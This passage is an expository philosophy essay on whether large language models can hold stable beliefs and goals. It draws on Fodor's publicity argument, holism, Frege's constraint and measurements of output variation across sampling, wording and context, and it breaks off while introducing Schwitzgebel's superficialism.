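# Whether language models can have stable beliefs and goals under intentional explanation

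## Explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals, and how a language model produces an answer

An intentional explanation explains what someone does by citing their beliefs, desires, goals and intentions. People ordinarily make sense of one another this way, and philosophers of mind have long argued about what has to be true of a person for such explanations to work. The same question now arises for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People already say that a chatbot "thinks" the meeting is on Tuesday or "wants" to be helpful. But a chatbot's answer can change when a user rewords a question, and sometimes even when the user repeats it exactly. So it is unclear whether anything in the system is stable enough to count as a belief or a goal.

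### What an intentional explanation contains

A woman takes an umbrella as she leaves the house. Why? She believed it would rain and she wanted to stay dry.

That explanation involves two mental states, each with an attitude and a content. The attitude is believing or wanting, and the content is what she believes or wants, namely that it will rain or that she stays dry. Philosophers call such a state a propositional attitude. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and a sentence shares it with its German translation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", for a subject, an attitude and a proposition. The attitude can change while the content stays the same. For example, she believes that it will rain, while her neighbour, who has a dry garden, hopes that it will.

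Beliefs and desires differ in what should change when they don't match the world. Suppose a woman believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If the sky stays clear, her belief was false and she should drop it. If she gets soaked, her desire is unsatisfied, but there was nothing wrong with the desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes this as a difference in direction of fit, because a belief is supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to come to fit a desire. Goals have the same direction of fit as desires.

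Contents have parts too. The thought that it will rain and the thought that umbrellas keep off rain both contain the concept RAIN (philosophers write concepts in capitals). Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call concepts the building blocks of thoughts. In their example, Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, so she comes to believe that Dave is taller than Ben. On the view they treat as the default in cognitive science, DAVE, CATHY and TALLER are word-like symbols in Sue's head that she recombines. Other philosophers take a concept to be an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and draw conclusions about them, and others take it to be an abstract object, the meaning of a word.

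A generalisation about how people act connects the woman's beliefs and desires to her taking the umbrella. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed one in 1987. If someone wants that P, believes that P will not happen unless Q does, and believes that she can bring Q about, then, all else being equal, she tries to bring Q about. If P is "I stay dry" and Q is "I take the umbrella", the woman's behaviour follows. The generalisation also covers what she would have done in other circumstances. If she had expected sunshine, she would have left the umbrella in the stand, and anyone who knew her beliefs and desires could have predicted that.

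The phrase "all else being equal" is needed because she might forget the umbrella or have a seizure in the hallway. Fodor replied that every science apart from basic physics has generalisations with exceptions, and that people are rather good at spotting the exceptions to those about beliefs and desires. In the 1950s, philosophers also objected to attempts to define a belief by the behaviour it leads to, because beliefs and desires produce behaviour only in combination. Someone who expects rain but likes getting wet leaves the umbrella at home, and so does someone who expects rain but thinks umbrellas are useless. Nobody can therefore infer a single belief from a single act, and the same caution applies to a single line of text from a chatbot.

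### Why the states have to last

Suppose the woman's belief had lasted only as long as it took her to say "it's going to rain". It would explain why she said that, but not why she later reached for the umbrella, because the belief would be gone by then.

Most of what people use beliefs to explain stretches over time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then mentions it to a ten-year-old daughter while they watch a video about molluscs. The belief explains the remark because Kai still had it. Fodor's favourite example was a phone call. A stranger in Arizona invites him to lecture, and he replies that he will be on the 3 p.m. flight. Days later and thousands of miles away, the stranger meets him at the airport. The call was enough to predict where both would be, but only because their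 beliefs and intentions held in the meantime. Philosophers call an attitude "standing" when it is inactive, as Kai's belief was for those several days, and "occurrent" when it is active in thought or action.

The explanation requires the woman's belief to last only until she gets evidence that bears on whether it is true. If she looks out and sees blue sky in every direction, she ought to stop expecting rain. A state that survived all contrary evidence would look more like a fixation than a belief.

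The concepts must also stay the same from one belief to the next. Sue's conclusion about Dave and Ben follows only if CATHY picks out the same person in both of her beliefs. Many philosophers generalise this into a requirement, called publicity, that different people, and one person at different times, can have the same concepts and thoughts.

### From prompt to answer

A language model is an artificial neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function whose output depends on its input and on a huge set of numbers called weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide training, the process that sets the weights, into two stages. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of text, often trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one).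 The result is a base model, which continues a passage plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of prompts with suitable responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, so that helpful, honest and harmless answers become more probable. Talk of a chatbot's goals is usually based on the effects of post-training, which gives the system its consistent way of responding.

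After training, a user's question does not alter the model's weights. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, changes from one use to the next. It consists of the question, any instructions from the company running the service, and the conversation so far. The prompt occupies the context window, which Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, defines in *Context windows* as all the text the model can reference while generating a response, including the response itself. Anthropic compares the window to a "working memory", separate from the text the model learned from. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, the window holds a million tokens. Something like Kai's belief about snails could therefore be in the weights, where it would be available in every conversation, or in the context window, where it would be gone when the next conversation starts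 unless someone put it back.

The model uses its weights and the text in its context window to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, and the software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. The software then adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The formula has a setting, the temperature, that controls how much the random choice favours the front-runner. If $s_i$ is the score of option $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, then its probability is

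$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Say a user writes that the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, and asks whether to take an umbrella, yes or no. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose only two answers are in play and that "Yes" has a score of 2 and "No" a score of 0. (The numbers are made up.)

| Temperature | Scores divided by temperature | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 and 0 | 98% | 2% |
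| 1 | 2 and 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 73% | 27% |

If a hundred users send this prompt at temperature 1, the model will tell about 88 to take the umbrella and 12 to leave it. At temperature 2, it will tell about 27 to leave it. The weights and scores are the same in all three rows.

The 88% changes with the sampling temperature, a setting that has nothing to do with umbrellas or weather, so it would be a mistake to read it as the model being 88% sure. Fixing the temperature doesn't solve the problem, because the probabilities attach to strings of text, and the same opinion can be expressed as "Yes", "Definitely" or "I would". Keeling and Street, whose 2025 work Millière and Buckner discuss, argue that there is no reliable way to infer a degree of belief in a proposition from the probability of a token.

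Real answers are also longer than one word, and a random pick early on can change everything after it. Many current models produce a stretch of reasoning before they answer, which adds more random picks. Claude Fable 5.2 always does this, though the amount of reasoning varies with the request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the temperature setting out of their requests to Fable 5.2.

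Millière and Buckner say that people commit the redescription fallacy when they conclude that a language model cannot believe anything because it only predicts tokens. They find two mistakes in this reasoning. Post-training optimises the model for things other than predicting the next token, and the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. For example, a network trained only to predict text may have learned a way of solving equations. Their reply weakens this argument against beliefs in language models, but it doesn't show that the models have any. That question requires looking at how trained models behave and what goes on inside them.

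### Three ways an answer can vary

"The model's answers change" can mean several things, and they bear differently on whether it has beliefs.

Sampling variation is the difference between answers to the same prompt, like the 88 and the 12 above. It often persists even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test on a version of the Qwen3 model. Engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The texts differed because servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. This creates tiny discrepancies, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is ranked first. When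 the engineers made the calculation independent of batch size, all thousand texts were identical.

The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words about where Feynman was born. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is in New York City, so nobody would attribute different beliefs to two people because they gave these different answers. A count of differing texts will therefore overstate how much the content differs.

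Wording variation is a difference in a model's answers to prompts that ask the same thing in different words. "Should I take an umbrella?" and "Is an umbrella worth taking?" call for the same advice if the forecast is the same. If the advice differs by more than sampling would produce, the phrasing caused the difference, even though it has no bearing on whether it will rain. This kind of variation seems the hardest to reconcile with attributing to the model a belief about the rain.

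Context variation arises when the prompt adds new evidence, pressure or a role. If the user reports that the forecast chance of rain has dropped to 5%, the answer should change, and a model that kept recommending the umbrella would be a weaker candidate for having beliefs. If the user merely insists that the answer is wrong, it should stay the same, although pressure and evidence can overlap, since a meteorologist's disagreement is itself a kind of evidence. Instructing the model to answer as someone who loves getting wet may change "Yes" to "No" without changing what the answer implies about the weather, just as an actor's lines don't change the actor's opinions.

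*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models' factual judgments shifted with paraphrasing, with the surrounding context, and when users disagreed with or contradicted them. It also distinguishes how strongly a model supports a claim from how well that support holds up alongside other claims the model treats as plausible. For example, a model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its support for "Oslo is in Norway" would then be more fragile than its support for "Paris is in France".

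### The question

A belief or goal attributed to a language model can explain what the model does, in the way that the woman's belief and desire explain why she takes an umbrella, only if the same attribution applies across many samples and many wordings of a prompt. The belief or goal would also have to change in response to evidence but not when someone merely insists that it should. If the philosophers who demand publicity are right, its content would have to be built from concepts that the model keeps from one occasion to the next and shares with the people explaining its behaviour.

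In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether an observer can infer a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief, and use it to predict how the model will respond to new prompts. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs if and only if attributing them predicts or explains its behaviour well enough, so sufficiently good predictions would settle whether the model has beliefs. Philosophers who hold that a belief is an internal state with a particular role would still need to know what in the model makes the predictions succeed.

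Whether language models have beliefs and goals is a separate question from whether they are conscious. Many theorists allow attitudes that never become conscious; a standard, if disputed, example is a speaker's knowledge of the grammar of her own language. Millière and Buckner likewise hold that some limited form of agency in systems built on language models would not imply that those systems are conscious. John Searle, by contrast, argued that a mental state must be at least potentially conscious. On his view, a system that could never be conscious would have no beliefs, however stable its answers.

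## Why intentional explanation is said to need shareable concepts

The best-known argument that concepts must be public comes from Jerry Fodor, who also proposed the generalisation that covered the woman with the umbrella. The argument, set out in *Concepts: Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong* (1998), depends on the fact that intentional explanations usually apply to more than one person.

### Fodor's argument from explanation

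Suppose Maria comes in from a run and goes straight to the kitchen tap. We might explain this by saying that she was thirsty, wanted water, and believed the tap would give her some. This explanation relies on a generalisation, "thirsty people seek water", which also covers a child at a drinking fountain and a hiker at a stream.

1. An intentional explanation treats what someone did as an instance of a generalisation about people who believe or want certain things.
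2. The generalisation covers a person only if she has the beliefs or desires that it mentions.
3. Beliefs and desires have concepts as parts of their contents, so two people have the same desire for water only if they have the same concept WATER.
4. "Thirsty people seek water" does cover a great many people.
5. So a great many people have the same concept WATER.

Fodor pointed out that if everyone else's concept WATER were different from his, he would be the only person who had ever wanted a drink of water. The generalisation that thirsty people seek water would be true only of him, and other people couldn't state it, because the word "water" would express a different concept when they used it.

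Fodor wanted concepts to be shareable despite very large differences in knowledge and culture. He thought that he and Aristotle both had FOOD, that he and Einstein both had TRIANGLE, and that a four-year-old has HOUSE. If a theory implied otherwise, he took this as a strong reason to doubt the theory. In his view, Maria's concept and the hiker's are separate symbols of the same type, just as two printed copies of "dog" are separate patches of ink but the same word.

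Some philosophers reject step 1 because they think intentional explanations aren't causal, or that a desire explains an action only in the way solubility explains why sugar dissolves. Fodor admitted he had nothing to offer them. But most of the dispute has been about step 3, and how strictly "the same" has to be understood there.

### Communication and memory

Lalumera (2005), in *Are Concepts Public?*, finds a second argument in the same passage, about communication. Words express concepts, so if Maria asks a waiter for water and the word expresses one concept for her and another for him, he has understood something other than what she said. Onofri (2017), in *The Publicity of Thought*, bases publicity on the view that a hearer who understands a speaker comes to grasp the same thought the speaker has. The philosopher Richard Heck called this the "natural" picture of communication, but went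 on to reject it. Disagreement also seems to require shared thoughts. If Maria says that tap water is safe and the waiter denies it, there should be a single thought that she accepts and he rejects.

A version of the argument concerns one person over time and rests on memory. If Kai's concept SNAIL had been replaced after Kai read about snails but before Kai mentioned them to the child, the remark would have expressed a different belief from the one Kai formed while reading. Onofri's principle is that someone who has a thought at one time can have the same thought later, provided her memory works. People also communicate with their later selves, for example when they write a shopping list. Fodor suspected that anyone who denied that different people share concepts would end up denying that one person keeps the same concepts over time.

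### Three grades of publicity

To explain what it takes for two people to have the same concept, Lalumera distinguishes a concept's reference, the thing or kind of thing it is about, from its cognitive content, which is whatever makes two concepts of one thing different. Someone can have two concepts of the planet Venus, THE MORNING STAR and THE EVENING STAR, without knowing that they have the same reference. This distinction gives her three grades of publicity.

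| What two people have in common | Example | What it would let us explain |
|---|---|---|
| Same reference, same cognitive content | They recognise dogs, and reason about them, in exactly the same way | Why a generalisation holds of both without adjustment, and how one can reject the very thought that the other accepts |
| Same reference, similar cognitive content | Both expect dogs to bark and bite, but only one knows about their diseases | Why both back away from a large growling dog |
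| Same reference only | One has climbed the Eiffel Tower and the other has seen it on a mug | How they can talk about the same building, and point to it |

Fodor had the strictest grade in mind. He used it to argue against the many theories that treat a concept as a structured ability to sort things into categories. On these theories, a vet and a postman have different concepts of dogs, because they know different things about dogs and so recognise and reason about them differently. Fodor's own theory, atomism, lets them share the concept DOG, because it gives the concept no internal structure and takes its content to be just what it refers to.

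Lalumera replies that communication needs only sameness of reference, since a hearer who knows what a speaker is talking about meets the minimal condition for understanding her. Psychological generalisations need more, namely similar cognitive content. Neither requires strictly identical content, so Fodor's argument does not rule out the theories he attacked.

In *The Myth of Concept Publicity*, Duhau Girola (2012) is surely right that sameness of reference isn't enough to explain what people do. She uses the story of Oedipus, who married Jocasta without knowing that she was his mother. People who want to avoid marrying their mothers generally succeed. Oedipus wanted to avoid it too, and his concepts JOCASTA and MY MOTHER referred to the same woman. Someone who knew only what his concepts referred to would therefore have predicted that he wouldn't marry Jocasta.

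Her claim about communication is less secure. In *Communicating and Disagreeing with Distinct Concepts*, Valente discusses a case by the philosopher Brian Loar. Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning, and neither realises that he is the man now being interviewed on television. Smith says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television, and Jones thinks he means the man on the train. Jones has the right man in mind but has still misunderstood Smith. So communication needs more than sameness of reference, though the extra requirement may only be a guarantee that the match is not an accident.

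### Does similarity presuppose identity?

Philosophers and psychologists who deny that people have the same concepts usually say that similar concepts are enough for intentional explanation. Fodor thought nobody had explained what it means for concepts to be similar without tacitly assuming that some concepts are the same.

Suppose Nora and Tom both believe that George Washington was the first American president and that he cut down a cherry tree, but only Nora believes that he wore false teeth. It seems natural to call their concepts of Washington similar because most of their beliefs about him match. If each has ten beliefs about him and nine match, the similarity might be 0.9. But counting nine matches requires treating Nora's belief that he was the first president as the same belief as Tom's. If it is the same belief, Nora and Tom share the concepts in it, including PRESIDENT, so at least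 some concepts are public. If the two beliefs are only similar, their similarity also needs explaining, and comparing further beliefs will raise the same question.

Fodor found the same difficulty in other measures of similarity. One compares how probable two people consider various propositions. Someone who has barely heard of Millard Fillmore might put the chance that he was president at 7%, while a historian puts it close to 100%, but both are judging the same proposition. Another measure, from the philosopher Paul Churchland, treats concepts as positions in a space with many dimensions. Two people's concepts of Richard Nixon might sit at different points on a scale of crookedness, but then both of their spaces need a dimension for crookedness. Fodor was willing to accept that similarity matters in psychology, and even that every useful generalisation might turn out to be about people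 with similar beliefs, but he objected that there was no independent account of similarity.

Prinz and Clark, in *Putting Concepts to Work*, start from the view that concepts are for guiding action. In the reply that Lalumera quotes, they say that two people can represent a cat using some of the same features. They want to explain coordinated behaviour, such as people pointing to the same animal when they use the word "mule" or going to a chiropractor when their backs hurt, and this doesn't require a perfect match. That may well be true, but Fodor wanted an explanation of phrases like "some of the same features".

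Lalumera fills the gap by denying that the features have to be concepts. People sort animals partly using stored images and remembered perceptions, and two people's visual systems can respond to the same outline without either person having any belief about outlines. The comparison then ends in something nonconceptual that both people have, so it isn't circular. This works well for DOG but is harder to apply to MORTGAGE, since there is very little to see. Lalumera gives MORTGAGE, ELECTION and POETRY as examples of concepts that people can acquire only through language. She argues that conversation makes such concepts converge, because people exchange information about a common topic and adjust their use of a word to match other speakers' use. This explains how two people's concepts of a mortgage could have become similar, but not what their similarity consists in. It also assumes that experience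 can change concepts, which she admits a strong nativist would dispute.

Duhau Girola concedes to Fodor that similarity may presuppose a notion of identity, but replies that we have such a notion, even if no two people's concepts ever satisfy it. Lengths seem to work like this, since no two planks are exactly equal and a carpenter can still say how close they are. But the carpenter relies on a ruler that applies the same scale to both planks, and Fodor was asking what could provide a common scale for concepts.

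Reference could be what we hold fixed when we compare concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) describes "two factor" theories, on which a word has one kind of meaning that settles what it refers to and another that depends on the inferences people make with it. On these theories, Nora's and Tom's beliefs match if they are true in the same circumstances, and counting matches presupposes only the weakest grade of publicity. Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nothing in such a theory holds the two kinds of meaning together, so a word could play the role of "water" in people's inferences but refer to the number four. Two-factor theorists need to answer this objection, but they at least have something to hold fixed.

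In *The Publicity of Concepts*, Misenheimer doubts that similarity between concepts could replace sharing them. People ordinarily distinguish real disagreement from talking past each other, and he thinks this distinction depends on whether the speakers share a thought. He argues that any theory that treats having a concept as an individual matter, including Fodor's, cannot account for this distinction. His alternative ties concepts closely to the words of a public language, an idea related to social externalism.

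### Why holism makes sharing almost impossible

Holism is the view that a concept's identity depends on all or very many of its links to other concepts. These links connect even distant concepts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "squirrel" is linked to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia". If each word's meaning depends on the words it is linked to, a change anywhere in the language affects the meaning of every word.

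The usual argument for holism begins with the claim that some inferences are part of a concept's identity. Someone who did not infer "animal" from "squirrel" would hardly seem to have the concept SQUIRREL. W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that there is no principled way to distinguish such inferences from those that merely reflect what a person happens to believe. If some inferences count and there is no such distinction, then apparently they all count. Philosophers who want to avoid this conclusion have to defend a distinction or deny, as Fodor did, that inferences matter to a concept's identity.

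Under strict holism, two people share a concept only if they agree about everything connected with it. Suppose, generously, that Nora and Tom have a 99% chance of agreeing on each of a thousand questions connected with water, independently of the rest. The chance that they agree on all thousand is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. One person's concepts also change whenever she gains a new belief. When Maria learns that the Seattle Zoo has four elephants, her concept ELEPHANT changes, and so do all her others. Margolis and Laurence (1998), in *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content*, call this instability perhaps the chief difficulty for holistic theories of meaning.

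If any difference in belief changed what words mean, nobody could change her mind about whether dogs make good pets, because the sentence "dogs make good pets" would mean something different when she rejected it than when she accepted it. Two people couldn't disagree about it either. They could communicate only if they already agreed about everything, and then neither could tell the other anything new. No generalisation would cover two people who are thirsty. A person's own reasoning would also suffer, because a new conclusion would change the meanings of the words in its premises.

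Holists have several replies that don't appeal to similarity. One, from Akeel Bilgrami, is that only some of a person's beliefs matter in a given situation. If a host asks whether a guest wants sugar in her coffee, all that matters is that sugar is sweet and has a certain look and texture, and they probably agree about that. But if they disagree about something relevant, they still don't share a concept. Bilgrami proposes leaving the disputed belief out of the concept, but that makes the concept less useful for explaining behaviour, since people often act on the beliefs they disagree about.

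Other holists base a word's meaning on the beliefs of a whole community, or on the inferences people ought to make with the word. The first view gives everyone in the community the same meaning at any one time, but expert opinion changes daily, so the meaning would too. The inferences people ought to make about gold are more stable than the ones they do make, but they still change with things like the price of platinum. None of these replies removes the instability completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that holists might combine them.

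### The astronomer and Frege's constraint

Although holism makes it hard for people to share concepts, the case of Venus is a reason not to identify concepts by their reference alone. People once called Venus "Hesperus" when they saw it in the evening and "Phosphorus" when they saw it in the morning. An astronomer who doesn't know that both names refer to Venus could believe that Hesperus is bright and that Phosphorus is not, without being irrational.

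Frege's constraint, named after the logician Gottlob Frege, is the principle that if someone can rationally accept one thought about a thing and reject another, the thoughts are different. So the astronomer's two thoughts are different, although both are about Venus. Her behaviour supports this, since she'll set an alarm for dawn if she wants to observe Phosphorus but not if she wants to observe Hesperus.

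Keeping the astronomer rational conflicts with publicity, because it requires drawing fine distinctions among her own thoughts, while making shared thoughts common requires ignoring most of the differences between people's thoughts. If reference identifies a thought, everybody who thinks that Venus is bright has the same thought, but the astronomer contradicts herself. If inferential links identify it, she is consistent but shares her thoughts with almost nobody.

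Duhau Girola shows that a compromise, identifying a concept by the description a person associates with it, neither satisfies Frege's constraint nor makes concepts shareable. Bob, for example, thinks that there are two men called Albert Einstein, and all he believes about either is that he was a famous German physicist of the twentieth century. Frege's constraint requires Bob's two concepts to be distinguished, but the same description goes with both. Hardly anyone else associates exactly that description with Einstein, so Bob shares his concept with almost no one.

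Valente (2020), in *Thinking Alike*, points out that Frege's constraint only compares the thoughts of one person at one time. By itself, it does not determine whether the astronomer and her assistant have the same thought. A problem arises when a theory uses the same standard to compare thoughts between people, as in an argument of Heck's that Onofri reconstructs. Rose and Al are looking at a bottle from different sides. Rose says "That bottle is half-empty", and Al, who can see which bottle she means, agrees. If Al were standing where Rose is, however, he would take it for a different bottle and say that it was not half-empty. By Frege's constraint, the thought he has from his own side differs from the one he would have from hers. The latter seems to be the same as Rose's thought, because the view is the same. So when Al agrees with Rose, his thought is not the same as hers. But he understands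 her, and publicity requires that they have the same thought if he does.

### Weakening publicity

Duhau Girola gives up publicity in its strict form and keeps Frege's constraint. She argues that nobody has a plausible way to explain Oedipus without either attributing two concepts of Jocasta to him or calling him irrational. What publicity was meant to explain is easier to explain without it. People live in the same surroundings, so many of their concepts refer to the same things, and where that isn't enough, their concepts are similar.

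She declines to say how similar concepts must be. If two people communicated and the same generalisations apply to both, she counts their concepts as similar enough. She thinks a general theory of sufficient similarity would get the order of explanation backwards, and she leaves it to empirical research to find out how two particular people represent what they are discussing.

If "similar enough" just means that the generalisation worked, then similarity can't explain why it worked, and nobody can use it to predict whether the generalisation will hold for the next person. A psychologist who measured similarity beforehand could make such predictions, but she would need the kind of measure that Fodor asked for.

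### Individuating thoughts by their relations

Onofri thinks that the conflict comes from comparing thoughts by resemblance instead of by how they are connected. He calls two thoughts linked when their thinkers know that the thoughts are about the same thing and attribute the same property to it. Rose and Al know that they are talking about one bottle, so the thought Al agrees with is Rose's. The thought that Al would have from Rose's side is not linked to hers, however alike the views are, because he would take it to be about another bottle. The astronomer doesn't know that Hesperus is Phosphorus, so her two thoughts are unlinked and therefore different. Smith's and Jones's thoughts are also unlinked, because the two don't know that they are thinking about the same man.

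Sameness has to carry over from one pair to the next, and linking doesn't. If Ann's thought is linked to Bea's, and Bea's to Carl's, Ann and Carl may never have heard of each other. Onofri therefore allows chains. If $L$ is the linking relation, then

$$t_a = t_b \iff t_a \, L \, t_1,\; t_1 \, L \, t_2,\; \ldots,\; t_n \, L \, t_b \ \text{ for some } t_1, \ldots, t_n$$

or $t_a$ is linked to $t_b$ directly. Chains of conversation and memory can in this way spread a thought across a whole community.

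These links may make too many thoughts count as the same. Suppose the astronomer talks to a colleague who knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Her thought that Hesperus is bright is linked to his, and on another day so is her thought that Phosphorus is bright. His two thoughts are linked to each other because he knows the identity. A chain therefore connects the astronomer's two thoughts, which makes them the same thought and violates Frege's constraint. Onofri accepts that "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" express one thought for someone like the colleague, but he lists this among the issues still to settle because many philosophers reject it.

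Schroeter and Schroeter describe a different connection in *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*. Someone who sees a photo of Emmanuel Macron may think that he is young for a head of state, then wonder whether he is shorter than Napoleon. It seems obvious to her, beyond rational doubt and without need of evidence, that both thoughts are about Macron. They attribute this appearance to something like a mental file, in which her mind stores whatever it treats as information about one topic. Memory connects the file to its earlier stages, and hearing the name "Macron" connects it to other people's files. They call the resulting network a representational tradition.

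On this account, two uses involve the same concept if they belong to one tradition, if the ways people understand the concept haven't drifted too far apart, and if the tradition as a whole is about one thing. Cases like "Madagascar" motivate the second condition. In Gareth Evans's telling, the name once belonged to part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island. The name stayed in continuous use, but early and late speakers were thinking of different places. Within these limits, people can keep the concept of Macron while learning and forgetting a great deal about him, or even while doubting that he is president of France.

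A problem similar to the astronomer's affects this account too. In Saul Kripke's example, Peter has heard of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician but doesn't realise they are the same man. He has two files, and both belong to the public tradition for the name. The Schroeters admit that this is a compelling objection to their conditions as they stand. They say that Peter hasn't fully mastered the public concept and that their account needs a further condition, which they do not formulate. In a thesis, Valente argues against relational accounts more generally, on the grounds that relations of this kind are neither necessary nor sufficient for publicity.

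Even if someone repaired these accounts, they might not give Fodor what he wanted. For the Schroeters, a shared concept mainly sets standards of correctness, such as which beliefs contradict each other. They explicitly contrast this with explaining and predicting how a person reasons. A tradition can include a chemist and a toddler who both have WATER but would do different things with a glass of it. The account explains how the two can disagree about water, but predicting what either will do requires knowing how that person understands it.

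### Communication between distinct concepts

Valente tries to do without shared concepts. He assumes that a concept's identity depends on the rule that guides its use and determines what it applies to. In 1846, the mathematician Le Verrier used "Neptune" for whatever was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Valente imagines a brother, Baptiste, who knows only that Neptune is something astronomical that Le Verrier constantly talks about. Baptiste uses the name for whatever his brother means by it. The brothers follow different rules, so they have different concepts, yet they can still agree that Le Verrier is too obsessed with Neptune.

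According to Valente, this is possible because Baptiste can tell from his own rule that he and his brother are talking about the same thing, if they are talking about anything. Smith and Jones had no such guarantee. Valente therefore revises publicity. People who communicate or agree need not have the same concept, but their rules must put them in a position to know that their words apply to the same things.

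Two people's concepts can be guaranteed to have the same reference without the people communicating. In one example, Dolores is travelling in a country whose language she doesn't speak, and she overhears a sound and decides to use a concept for whatever it refers to. If the sound was a word, her concept is sure to have the same reference as the local speaker's, but nobody would call that communication. Valente answers that Baptiste knows more about his brother's intentions than Dolores knows about the speaker's, including that "Neptune" is a name for a single thing, but leaves open how much a person has to know. In other cases, sameness of reference seems hard to guarantee. When experimenters asked Dutch speakers to colour in the arm on a drawing of a body, half stopped at the wrist and half went on to the fingertips. Even if the two groups' concepts differ in reference, it would be extreme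 to conclude that they can never disagree about arms.

Valente's proposal answers much of the communication argument but less of the argument from explanation. If Le Verrier and Baptiste both want to see Neptune, Le Verrier will point a telescope where the calculations put it, while Baptiste will have no idea where to look. A generalisation about what people do when they want to see Neptune would have to treat them differently, even though they understand each other.

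### Does explaining one agent need sharing?

Fodor's argument concerns generalisations about many people, but an explanation may be about Maria alone. WATER must then be the same concept in her desire for water and in her belief that the tap supplies it, just as CATHY had to be the same in Sue's two beliefs. If Maria put a bottle in the fridge before her run to drink afterwards, the concept must also last until she gets back. Neither requirement involves anyone else. A generalisation can also be about Maria alone. "When Maria is thirsty, she looks for water" covers many occasions, so it requires only that her concept stay the same over time.

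Usually, however, someone other than the agent gives the explanation. A neighbour who says that Maria wanted water uses his own concept to describe hers, and if the two referred to different things, he would be wrong about what she wanted. He also needs to know how she thinks of water, but he doesn't have to think of it that way himself. A reader can explain why Oedipus married Jocasta while knowing that she was his mother. So for the explainer and the agent, it seems to be enough that their concepts refer to the same thing and that the explainer knows something of the agent's point of view. Sharing between agents becomes important when the neighbour meets a stranger, because he doesn't know how she usually acts when she is thirsty and has to rely on what thirsty people generally do.

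Holism threatens constancy over time as much as it threatens sharing, because people learn things every day. Onofri also shows that the arguments against publicity between people apply just as well between a person and his earlier self. For example, someone watches David Hume signing copies of his *Treatise* and believes that Hume wrote it. Later he hears, wrongly, that Hume wrote another book with the same title. He now has two beliefs that he would express in the same words. Onofri identifies the old belief as the one that memory connects to the book signing.

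Keeping a belief can even require changing how one thinks it. Someone who truly thinks "it is raining now" today has to think "it was raining then" to keep that belief tomorrow. François Recanati, whose view Valente discusses, counts "now" and "then" as different concepts of that time when considering how things look to the thinker, but as the same concept when considering what continues from one day to the next. Strict sameness of cognitive content therefore seems too much to ask, even of one person with a good memory.

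### What a system would have to show

A person, an animal or a language model would have to meet one of the following standards. We compare the system with other agents if the explanation is meant to cover many of them, and with itself on other occasions if the explanation is meant to cover only that system.

- For the same reference and the same cognitive content, the system would have to apply a concept to the same things and reason with it in the same way each time. If a language model drew different conclusions about water from two wordings of one question, that would count against it. A relational account would ask instead for the right connection between the two uses, such as one through memory or conversation.
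- For the same reference and similar cognitive content, the system's inferences and classifications would have to overlap enough for the same generalisations to predict what it does. A language model could vary in detail from sample to sample and still pass. Whoever ran the test would have to say beforehand what counts as a match and how many matches are enough.
- For the same reference only, the system's concept would have to pick out the same thing each time, and not by luck. A language model that used "water" for water in one conversation and for petrol in the next, with nothing in the prompt to account for the switch, would fail. One that expressed different opinions about water in the two conversations could pass.

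## The case that varying outputs rule out beliefs

A model that tells one user that eggs are better than waffles, and tells the next user the opposite, seems to fail even the easier comparison, with itself on other occasions. Whatever produced the two answers, it doesn't look like a lasting opinion about breakfast. A sceptic can turn this into a general argument:

1. A belief is a state that recurs and can therefore explain many different actions.
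2. If a system had such a state, its answers would survive rewording and resampling.
3. Language models' answers do not survive them.
4. So language models do not have beliefs.

The argument is a reconstruction, since the philosophers who come closest to it hold only parts of it.

### Who holds which part

Schwitzgebel comes closest to making this case in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. On his view, to believe something is just to be disposed to act, feel and reason in certain ways, whatever mechanism produces those dispositions. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will refuse to wear them, recoil on seeing them and think less of a friend's taste for choosing them. To leave open whether language models feel anything, he defines a thinner state, "belief*", which requires only the right behaviour. A model believes* that Paris is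 the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it in other answers, rarely denies it and usually draws the obvious consequences. These dispositions must also be relatively stable unless new evidence comes in.

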